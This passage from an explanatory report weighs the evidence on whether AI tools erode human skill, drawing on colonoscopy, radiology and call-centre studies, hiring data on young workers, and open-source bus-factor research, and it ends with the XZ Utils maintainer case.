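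In patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 adenomas before the AI and 1.92 afterwards. Doctors who had become worse at searching would probably have found fewer in each patient, while a healthier mix of patients could leave this average unchanged. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate would have been 26.4 percent, so these five doctors account for about four points of the six-point decline. The study is too small to show why their rate fell more. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which could happen if those clinics had an unusually good three months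 before the AI arrived.

### No measurable decline in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

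| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did not get measurably better with the AI or measurably worse after it was removed. Between the first phase and the last, three of them found polyps less often and three more often.

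The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their 36.3 percent detection rate in the last phase mostly reflects which doctors were still doing procedures, rather than a lasting gain. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from the first phase, so there is no sign that the AI taught these doctors to find more polyps without it.

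*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023. The centre put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients who had AI with 2,356 similar patients who did not. They tracked detection with a running total that moves up or down after each procedure, which shows a gradual change sooner than yearly averages.

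Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced improved over time even in the rooms without it. Doctors who had been below that rate improved in the rooms with AI but showed no significant change in the rooms without it.

Some members of the better group probably had a lucky run when the researchers classified them, so the group would tend to do worse later by chance alone. This makes its improvement more convincing. The weaker group would tend to do better by chance, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also note that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The study had no doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have improved more without it.

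*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, is enthusiastic about the result but notes that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners, and involved developers of the AI system.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the Polish finding. The two studies' designs differ in several ways that could matter.

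| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was during unaided work | In use on other days | Removed | In use in other rooms |
| Time since the AI arrived | About 3 months | Several months | Up to 3 years |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma |
| Unaided detection by experienced doctors | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after | No decline found |

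Some of the gap between Poland and Norway may be chance. Both studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding something after the AI with the odds before, so 1 means no change. The ratio was 0.69 in Poland (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for Norway's experienced doctors (0.76 to 1.12). The intervals overlap, and a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 14.

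The Norwegian interval is also wide enough to include a decline that would matter. The starting figure was 28.3 percent, and the interval extends from about 23 percent to about 31 percent. A true decline of two to five percentage points would fit the results from both countries.

The choice of measure could also explain part of the gap. AI helps most with small adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the detection of adenomas of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5 to 33.7 percent. If doctors who rely on AI first become worse at spotting the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would miss much of the loss. The Polish results are compatible with this, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) after the AI was introduced as before. A loss confined to the smallest growths would also do patients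 less harm, since few of these ever become cancer.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegians did their final unaided procedures an average of about four months after their procedures with AI. They may have got back into the habit of searching for themselves, while the Polish doctors, who kept switching between working with and without AI, did not. The Japanese result counts against this explanation, because that centre also used AI in only some procedures and found no decline in three years.

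A gradual loss of skill should be largest where doctors had used AI the longest, but the only study to find a fall looked at the first three months. The Polish doctors also did 47 percent of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI in that period. In the experiments on forgetting, even people who stopped practising altogether took over six months to lose half their gains. A fall of one-fifth in three months is therefore too fast to be ordinary skill decay among doctors who had decades of experience and were still practising.

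The mix of patients also changed in Norway. The share of the experienced doctors' patients who came for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4 to 8.0 percent between the first phase and the last. Doctors find polyps in about half of these patients, compared with about a quarter of those who come with symptoms. Applying each group's detection rate to the new mix, we would expect the overall rate to fall by about 0.6 points, roughly half of the 1.1-point fall that Pedersen and colleagues observed. Only about 0.5 points of the fall could then be due to deskilling, although the wide interval around the observed fall still applies.

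The three studies are weak evidence that AI quickly makes experienced endoscopists worse. The only decline appeared in the study with the most obvious change in patients, and the longest study found none. The studies do not rule out a modest loss. Hospitals should worry most about doctors who have stopped doing unaided procedures altogether, and none of the studies followed such doctors.

### Radiologists who stopped using AI

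The colonoscopy studies all compared one group of patients before the AI with a different group after it. *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having radiologists reread the same images. Three senior radiologists had reported on 980 chest scans before they had AI to help them find lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. They then used AI for this for about 26 months. After they stopped, each reread their own old scans without it, and read them once more after three months without AI.

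The radiologists had originally reported at least one nodule in 37.8 percent of the scans. Just after they stopped using AI, they reported nodules in 26.5 percent. Three months later the figure was 43.2 percent. Most of the difference came from nodules of 5 millimetres or less.

A change in patients cannot explain these results, but it is unclear whether the radiologists' skill changed. Nobody established independently which nodules were real, so a radiologist who reported more may have found more real nodules or raised more false alarms. In the terms of Gan and Gan's model, the radiologists could have produced all three figures by changing only their threshold for raising an alarm, for example by deciding that tiny spots were not worth mentioning and later changing their minds.

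The final figure is also higher than the original one, which recovery of lost skill alone would not explain. By then the radiologists had seen each scan twice before, and they were reading for a study rather than for a patient's doctor. The study had no comparison group that had never used AI, which could have shown how much rereading alone changes the results.

If the drop was real, these radiologists were at their worst just after the AI stopped, when a hospital with a failed system would need them as a fallback. They would then have recovered within three months. Gan and Gan's simulated organisations recover in the same way, but most software failures end long before such a recovery could help.

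Few comparable studies of other clinicians exist. In an October 2026 review that did not aim to be exhaustive, Sánchez relied on the Polish study alone for evidence about unaided skill after exposure to AI, and classed it as a "signal" that needs further testing. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

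### Call-centre agents during software outages

Outages at a call centre provided an unplanned test of how agents worked without their AI assistant. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a company that sells business software. The agents answered customers by text chat, and the company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled and newer agents, while the most skilled gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

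The assistant occasionally failed for between a few minutes and a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it by running a test, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40 percent to almost 100 percent. If agents had only been copying the AI, they should have returned to their old speed during these outages.

During outages, agents finished chats faster than they had before the company introduced the AI assistant. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster than they had been originally, but those who had used it for three months were. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved the most. Agents who had often ignored them showed no improvement during outages, even after months of using the assistant.

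Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned from the AI. This is plausible, because the assistant was trained on conversations by the company's best agents and showed newer agents what an expert might write during real chats. Before that, agents had only short weekly coaching sessions, in which managers often told them to be quicker without explaining how.

The outage estimates are noisy, though, and the chats during outages were probably different in some way from the others, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Compared with chats before the AI was introduced, chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter when the assistant was down but only 10 to 15 percent shorter when it was working, and losing the assistant is unlikely to have made agents faster.

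They could also measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Without practice, people keep their speed better than their accuracy, so they are most likely to pass a test that measures only speed.

Many of the call-centre agents were still learning their job, whereas the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy research had learned theirs decades earlier. The outage results are therefore mainly evidence against never-skilling, at least when the assistant shows people good work and leaves them to handle the conversation. Like the trials with learners, they suggest that people can learn from AI if they engage with its output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the outage results by how closely agents had followed the AI, not by skill, so the results do not show whether the best agents had lost any skill.

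The AI learns from the best agents' conversations, but these agents came to follow its suggestions as often as everyone else, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top agents contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the AI may be worse at solving new problems. They found no sign of such a decline during the study, but if it happened, the company would depend on a few experts to teach the AI as well as to stand in for it.

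### Telling lost skill from reduced effort

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas may have become less able to recognise them, or may be searching less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues call their finding deskilling, but they attribute it mostly to reduced effort. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it.

There is also evidence that AI reduces people's effort while it is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking polyps. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study of people reading breast scans. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader caught fell from 71 to 39 percent, and readers looked at the cancers less often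 and more briefly. This is automation bias, and it appears too quickly to be a loss of skill. The Polish study left open whether the habit persists once the AI is off.

Doctors may also be directing their effort elsewhere, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call "skill reallocation" in a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel, or on deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure these other skills, so it cannot show whether the doctors improved at them. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues said their study was designed to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

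Before-and-after studies in clinics measure how doctors perform on an ordinary day, while simulator tests like those on the 747 pilots come closer to measuring what people can do when they try. Doctors' everyday performance affects patients whatever the reason for it. A hospital planning for an outage also needs to know how well its doctors could perform if they tried, because telling them the AI has failed might be enough to restore lost attention, but rebuilding lost skill would take practice.

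Testing the same doctors in the clinic and on recorded colonoscopies would distinguish reduced effort from lost skill. Researchers could mix recordings that contain known adenomas with recordings that contain none, and ask the doctors to find the adenomas without AI. Doctors who did as well as before on the recordings but worse in the clinic would have reduced their effort. Doctors who did worse on both would probably have lost skill, unless they had become less willing to raise an alarm, which would show up as fewer false alarms on the recordings without adenomas. The recordings would not test how well a doctor handles the camera. A comparison group of doctors who never received AI would show how much results would have changed anyway, for example because the patients had changed.

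Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Researchers would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 percent in the clinic, and more to allow for differences between doctors. The experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 1,100 in each phase.

Working out which doctors could manage without AI is harder still. Before they had any AI, the six experienced Norwegian doctors found adenomas in anywhere from 11.6 to 37.3 percent of colonoscopies. That spread is far wider than any change researchers have attributed to AI, although some of it must reflect differences between their patients. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided colonoscopies could have a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 38 percent. A hospital therefore cannot use a few months of routine records to count its capable doctors.

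## Hiring records and surveys on who is still being trained

The doctors and call-centre agents in those studies already had their jobs. Automation can also reduce a workforce's skill by keeping newcomers out, because people in many professions learn by doing simple work that a machine can now do. Junior programmers fix small errors in code, for example, and junior lawyers read through contracts. Juniors eventually become experts through the practice and correction they get from this work, but according to Becker's theory, employers have less reason to pay them for it once software can do it.

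The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience. This is a prediction, but hiring records can show whether fewer people are getting that experience.

### How long a hiring cut takes to reach the experts

Suppose a profession takes on 100 newcomers a year. Mastery takes ten years, and half of the newcomers leave before they reach it. The other half work as experts for 20 years and then retire. Each year 50 people become experts and 50 experts retire, so the number of experts stays at 1,000. The table shows what happens if employers then hire fewer newcomers.

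| Change in hiring | Experts after 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 800 |
| Falls by half | 1,000 | 875 | 750 | 500 |
| Stops for five years, then recovers | 1,000 | 750 | 750 | 750 |

If hiring falls by a fifth, the number of experts does not change for the first ten years, because everyone who will become an expert in that time is already in training. Suppose the profession notices after 15 years, when it has lost 50 experts. Even if employers immediately go back to hiring 100 people a year, the number of experts will keep falling for another ten years, to 850.

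The result depends on the other assumptions staying fixed. If employers hired 80 people a year but kept 62.5 percent of them until they reached mastery, they would still produce 50 experts a year. In the long run, experts could also make up the whole loss by retiring five years later. AI might shorten the training too, as it seems to have done for the call-centre agents. But if juniors let AI do their work and only 40 percent of them reached mastery, the profession would lose as many experts without any cut in hiring as it would by cutting hiring by a fifth.

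A profession with 800 experts does not depend on a few people, though some of its employers might. If a department shrinks from five experts to four, each available on 80 percent of days, the head-count formula gives a rise in days with no expert available from about one in 3,100 to one in 625, which is still rare. A moderate fall in hiring therefore creates a single point of failure only where very few people had the skill to begin with.

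### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most detailed evidence on newcomers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms, with the latest data from June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups. Software development and customer support are among the most exposed, while manual labour and cleaning are among the least.

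Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The number of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). With data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the number aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

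The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because more young people left or lost their jobs. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the task.

They present these results as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect, because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for several possible causes.

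| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Opportunity to work from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates are a plausible cause of the gap because they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the gap. However, that measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

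Adjusting for education matters more, halving the gap. Which figure is the better estimate depends on why employers wanted fewer young graduates. If the reason had nothing to do with AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is better. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

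Another explanation is that employers over-hired during the pandemic and later corrected. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs did grow unusually fast in 2020. Compared with the least exposed jobs, it rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall undid the boom and were complete by November 2022. Over-hiring alone would not explain the other 17 points, although the earlier swings show that these occupations can diverge for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

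The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which are larger than the average US firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large national survey. They found a gap of 2.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data for the same period. The gaps in the two sources were similar for professional, information and financial services (21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data). They differed mainly for education, health and public administration, where a change in the survey's weighting may account for some of the difference.

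The evidence that young people are missing from jobs exposed to AI is therefore strongest for private-sector office work. The size of the nationwide shortfall is uncertain, as is how much of it AI caused.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, last updated May 2026) compares firms to see whether those that hired fewer juniors were the ones using AI, which a comparison of occupations cannot show. It uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 US firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to bring generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

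From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then began to fall at the adopters, and within six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

The fall in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than they would have if their hiring had changed as it did at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall of about 80 percent, but they divide by 5.06 hires, which appears to be the average for all firms. Adopters are much larger and averaged 29.9 hires per quarter, about half of them junior, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25 percent.

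Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, before most of the adopters had advertised for anyone to introduce AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms had already stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms expected too much of AI, the fall could be temporary.

They also measured employment from the date of each firm's first advertisement for AI specialists. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters later and was down 8 percent after eight quarters, with no sign of a decline beforehand. A shock that hit every firm at once would not easily produce this pattern. Higher interest rates are also an unlikely cause, since unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021 had not affected junior employment at these firms differently than at others. But a firm might advertise for AI specialists and hire fewer juniors as parts of the same reorganisation, and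 the study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the reorganisation.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that, at firms that adopted AI, tasks AI can do became less common in job advertisements for juniors but not in those for senior staff. Senior tasks did not move into junior jobs. The statistical evidence for these changes is fairly weak. If they are real, the juniors who still get hired are losing routine practice without getting harder work to learn from. The share of juniors promoted each quarter rose by only 0.03 percentage points, so they are not moving up noticeably faster either.

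### Studies that find little effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official employment records. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including software development, law, accounting and teaching. Early-career employment had fallen in several of these occupations, much as in the United States. But it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not.

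Early-career workers held about 8 percent of the jobs, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an effect of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which were 43 percent of all workplaces. Chatbots at these workplaces therefore explain at most 0.14 points of the fall (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter of it.

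The two studies of firms define both adoption and junior workers differently. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is a smaller step than recruiting someone to build AI into the firm's work, and may have less effect on hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger's "juniors" made up 41 percent of staff at adopters, which means many were not newcomers. The Danish data end in December 2024, before the arrival of AI agents that can carry out whole tasks. If employers cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, firms that have not adopted it may cut as much as those that have. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their comparison would then understate the effect.

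Humlum and Vestergaard also found that Danes who used chatbots were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation since ChatGPT appeared, especially into IT support and office work. Experienced people who switch careers could replace some of the missing graduates as trainees, though the researchers found no such effect among teachers or accountants, who need years of formal education. They did not test whether the people who switched could do their new jobs without a chatbot.

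Other research finds little effect because it measures the whole labour market. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods, and that the change had begun before AI was widely used. It also found no relation between an occupation's exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, the Budget Lab has since found again that AI's effect on US employment is modest.

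These findings are compatible with the ADP results, which also show no widespread loss of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, so even a 19 percent shortfall among them would reduce total employment by less than 2 percent. A profession could stop training successors for several years before its total employment changed much.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* raises a more direct objection. Unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI, which suggests that the labour market is weak in general. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among occupations that employ few graduates, young workers' employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed. A weak market alone would not explain that difference.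 AI and a weak market could both be responsible, and the cohort example gives the same result whichever one kept the newcomers out.

### What workers and executives believe

In several surveys, people have reported whether they think AI is weakening their skills. None of these surveys tested anyone's performance without AI, so the answers are evidence only of what people believe.

In 2025, Hank Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues at Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, says the workers reported that generative AI made tasks feel easier, and that they were leaving problem-solving to the AI and concentrating on gathering and combining its answers. This fits the first step of the chain, in which the machine takes over the work. It doesn't show whether these workers could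 still solve the problems themselves, and some may have been saving effort on tasks they knew well.

In a US survey from June 2026, reported by Scientific American, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The article leaves out how many people answered and who ran the survey. The fear goes well beyond the clinical evidence, since only one of the three colonoscopy studies found a decline. Clinicians may be noticing changes that researchers have not yet measured, or they may be repeating what they have read about the Polish study. A survey that also asked how often clinicians still worked without AI would be more useful, because people can report their habits more reliably than their abilities.

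Executives gave similar answers when Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 70 of them in June 2026. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) reports that half said critical skills were eroding in their organisations. They thought judgement and the ability to frame problems were among the skills fading fastest. Even if the 70 had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 38 to 62 percent. Executives also rarely see their staff work unaided, and the consultancy has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on their workforces.

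The same survey found that only one company in ten had a plan to deal with lost skills, and that one in three had never discussed the problem. These figures are more credible than the executives' impressions of skill, because executives are likely to know whether their company has a plan. Few employers seem to be deliberately trying to prevent the loss of skills, though some may train people well without calling it a plan.

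### Fewer entrants, but no evidence of concentration

No dataset yet shows that AI is concentrating expertise in fewer people. The payroll records contain ages and occupations, and the LinkedIn data contain job titles and dates. Neither source records who could do the work without AI.

The records on experienced workers point away from concentration for now. In the ADP data, their numbers have grown in exposed occupations, and senior employment has kept rising at the US firms that adopted AI. If these people have kept their skills, more of them can act as a fallback today than in 2022. The cohort example suggests that a shortage would appear only in the 2030s, and only if hiring stays low. The number of young workers in exposed jobs is now 11 percent below its old level. If the number of newcomers to the imaginary profession stayed down by the same percentage, the profession would still have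 945 experts after 20 years, down from 1,000.

National totals could also hide employers' dependence on very few experts. A bank might have only one person left who understands a particular system, even as the number of programmers in the country grows. Some workforces, including those that maintain mainframe computers and run power grids, already depend on ageing experts, but that ageing began before generative AI and so cannot be evidence of its effects.

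Researchers could look for an early sign of dependence on a few experts by using payroll records to count the firms where only one or two experienced people remain in an occupation exposed to AI. If that number rose faster among firms that use AI than among similar firms that do not, AI would be a plausible cause. The researchers would then have to test how well those employees work without AI.

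## Old code and its few maintainers

Most programmers keep their code in a version-control system, which logs the author and date of every change. Unlike payroll records, these logs show who did the work. Researchers have used them to estimate, for millions of software projects, how many people each one depends on. The estimates bear on the fifth step of the chain, in which skill becomes concentrated in a few people. Much of the code predates AI coding tools, so the results also show how far expertise concentrates without AI.

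Nearly all of this research covers open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

### Computing a bus factor

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, set out a method that several later studies have used. It first works out who knows each file. Every developer who has changed the file gets a score:

3.293 + 1.098 × C + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + O)

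C is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. D is the number of changes the developer has made to it, O is the number other people have made, and ln is the natural logarithm. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file.

Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it six times. Ana scores 5.41 and Ben 3.51. Ben's score is only 65 percent of Ana's, so Ana counts as the sole author. Ben would need nine changes to count as an author too.

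The second step removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the bus factor. Suppose a project has ten files with these authors:

| Developer | Author of |
|---|---|
| Ana | Files 1 to 5 |
| Ben | Files 5 to 8 |
| Chloe | Files 9 and 10 |

If Ana leaves, six files still have an author, because Ben also knows file 5. If Ben leaves too, only two files do, so the bus factor is two.

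This method gives every file equal weight. If file 10 handled the payments and only Chloe understood it, the project would depend on her alone, but the method would not identify her. The choice of files can also greatly change the result. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of short installation recipes that outsiders had contributed, and 2 when they left them out.

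Other researchers define the bus factor differently. Piccolo, De Meo and colleagues (2026), in *The Theory and Practice of Computing the Bus-Factor*, describe an imaginary project with four tasks and nine people. One person works on all four tasks, and two others work on each. If the bus factor is the largest number of people who could leave with every task still covered, it is eight, because the one who stays could be the person who works on everything. It is seven if defined as the smallest number of departures that would leave more than half of the tasks with nobody. But once the person who connects the tasks has gone, the project splits into four pairs who may not know how their parts fit together. Piccolo and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that counts how many tasks remain connected as people leave, which gives about two.

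### How few people most projects depend on

In 2016, Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found that about two-thirds depended on one or two people. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) repeated the measurement on a larger sample. Two studies from 2026 used a simpler measure, the smallest number of people who together contributed half of the work. *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* (Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues) counted how many lines each person wrote in the current version of 80 large projects. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* counted changes in almost every public project its researchers could collect.

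| Study | Projects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avelino and colleagues, 2016 | 133 popular | 34% depend on one person, 31% on two |
| Avelino and colleagues, 2019 | 1,932 popular | 57% depend on one person, 25% on two |
| Pilone and colleagues, 2026 | 80 large | 52.5% depend on three people or fewer |
| *A Global Author-Identity Map*, 2026 | 189.9 million | 96.5% depend on one person |

The share that depends on one person was probably lower in 2016 than in 2019 because the earlier study left out the smallest of the popular projects. The last figure is less alarming than it looks because 84 percent of the 189.9 million projects have only ever had one developer, and many of these must be exercises or experiments that nobody else uses. But about 78 percent of the projects with more than one developer still depend on one person.

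That study also found a reason why earlier counts may have been too optimistic. Programmers often use several names or email addresses, and a computer counts each as a different person. If Ana made 60 of a project's 100 changes, 30 from a work address and 30 from a home address, it would seem to take two people to account for half of the work. When the researchers matched such identities across the whole collection, nearly two-thirds of the projects that had seemed to depend on at least two people turned out to depend on one. About 12 percent of the matches were wrong on a test set that people had labelled by hand.

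A project with many contributors can also contain parts that only one person knows. Pilone and colleagues give the text editor Emacs a bus factor of nine, but one person wrote most of its manual, and one person wrote most of the scripts that build and install it. Across the 80 projects, a single author wrote at least half of the lines in 87 percent of files. In folders that nobody had touched for five years, the figure was 97 percent. Equally detailed records of who does what at a bank or a hospital would probably show a similar pattern.

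Writing code is only a proxy for understanding it, since people also learn how a system works through code reviews and meetings. In *Bus Factor In Practice*, Jabrayilzade and Tüzün (2022) surveyed 269 engineers and proposed adding data on these activities, but this made the estimates only slightly better. The 2016 formula can also credit people with knowledge they have lost, because it doesn't account for forgetting. A developer of the programming language Clojure told Avelino and colleagues in 2015 that after enough time, even the person who wrote a piece of code comes back to it with "essentially fresh eyes".

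Developers were divided about the estimates. Avelino and colleagues asked them whether their projects would be in trouble if they lost the people the study had identified. Developers gave a clear answer for 57 projects. They agreed for 24, partly agreed for 6 and disagreed for 27. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else would take over.

### What happens when the key people leave

Avelino and colleagues tested that belief in the 2019 study. In 315 of the 1,932 projects, the key developers had all stopped contributing for at least a year. New key developers later took over 128 of these, or 41 percent. In about a quarter of the 315, the takeover came within a year.

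Some of these departures may have been long breaks. When the researchers checked their one-year rule, they found that 18 percent of key developers had at some point returned after more than a year without making changes. Some of the projects that never recovered may have needed little work because they were nearly finished, but the researchers found only one that described itself as complete.

In 86 percent of the recoveries, one new key developer took over, so most of the recovered projects again depended on very few people. About half of the projects recovered entirely through people who had contributed before. A large pool of occasional contributors did not seem to help, since the projects that recovered typically had fewer developers (32) than those that did not (47).

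The researchers also surveyed 33 of the new key developers. More than half had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the project's official copy, sometimes because the owners had disappeared. A friendly, active owner was the most common help, which suggests that a handover works better while the old expert is still there.

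Companies that use the software have little control over whether anyone maintains it. In an interview for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), an AI engineer described relying on a tool for labelling training data until its developer graduated and nobody maintained it. A company can hire someone to take over such a tool, but that person first has to learn it.

### XZ Utils and the lone maintainer

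XZ Utils is a set of free data compression programs included in many Linux systems. For years it depended on its original author, Lasse Collin, who maintained it in his spare time. Users complained that he was slow to deal with their requests. According to the blog post *til 25*, Collin replied that he knew about the backlog and was struggling with his mental health. Several people kept pressing him to step down or find another maintainer. Collin reminded them that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". He had long wanted to share the work or hand it over, but a successor would need the skills, the time and a lasting interest in the software.

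Someone using the name Jia Tan offered to help with XZ and became its second maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers that ran the software. Andres Freund, a developer who did not work on XZ, found it in late March, before most users had installed the new version.

The project failed because Collin, who could still do the work, had more of it than he could manage and nobody qualified to share it. Nobody involved had lost a skill to automation. Because Collin was overworked, nobody had time to check the work of the newcomer, Jia Tan, closely. Judged by head count, the project would have seemed safer when Jia Tan joined, because the number of maintainers had doubled. But a second expert makes a project safer only if that person is trustworthy, and an overworked expert does not have time to judge that.

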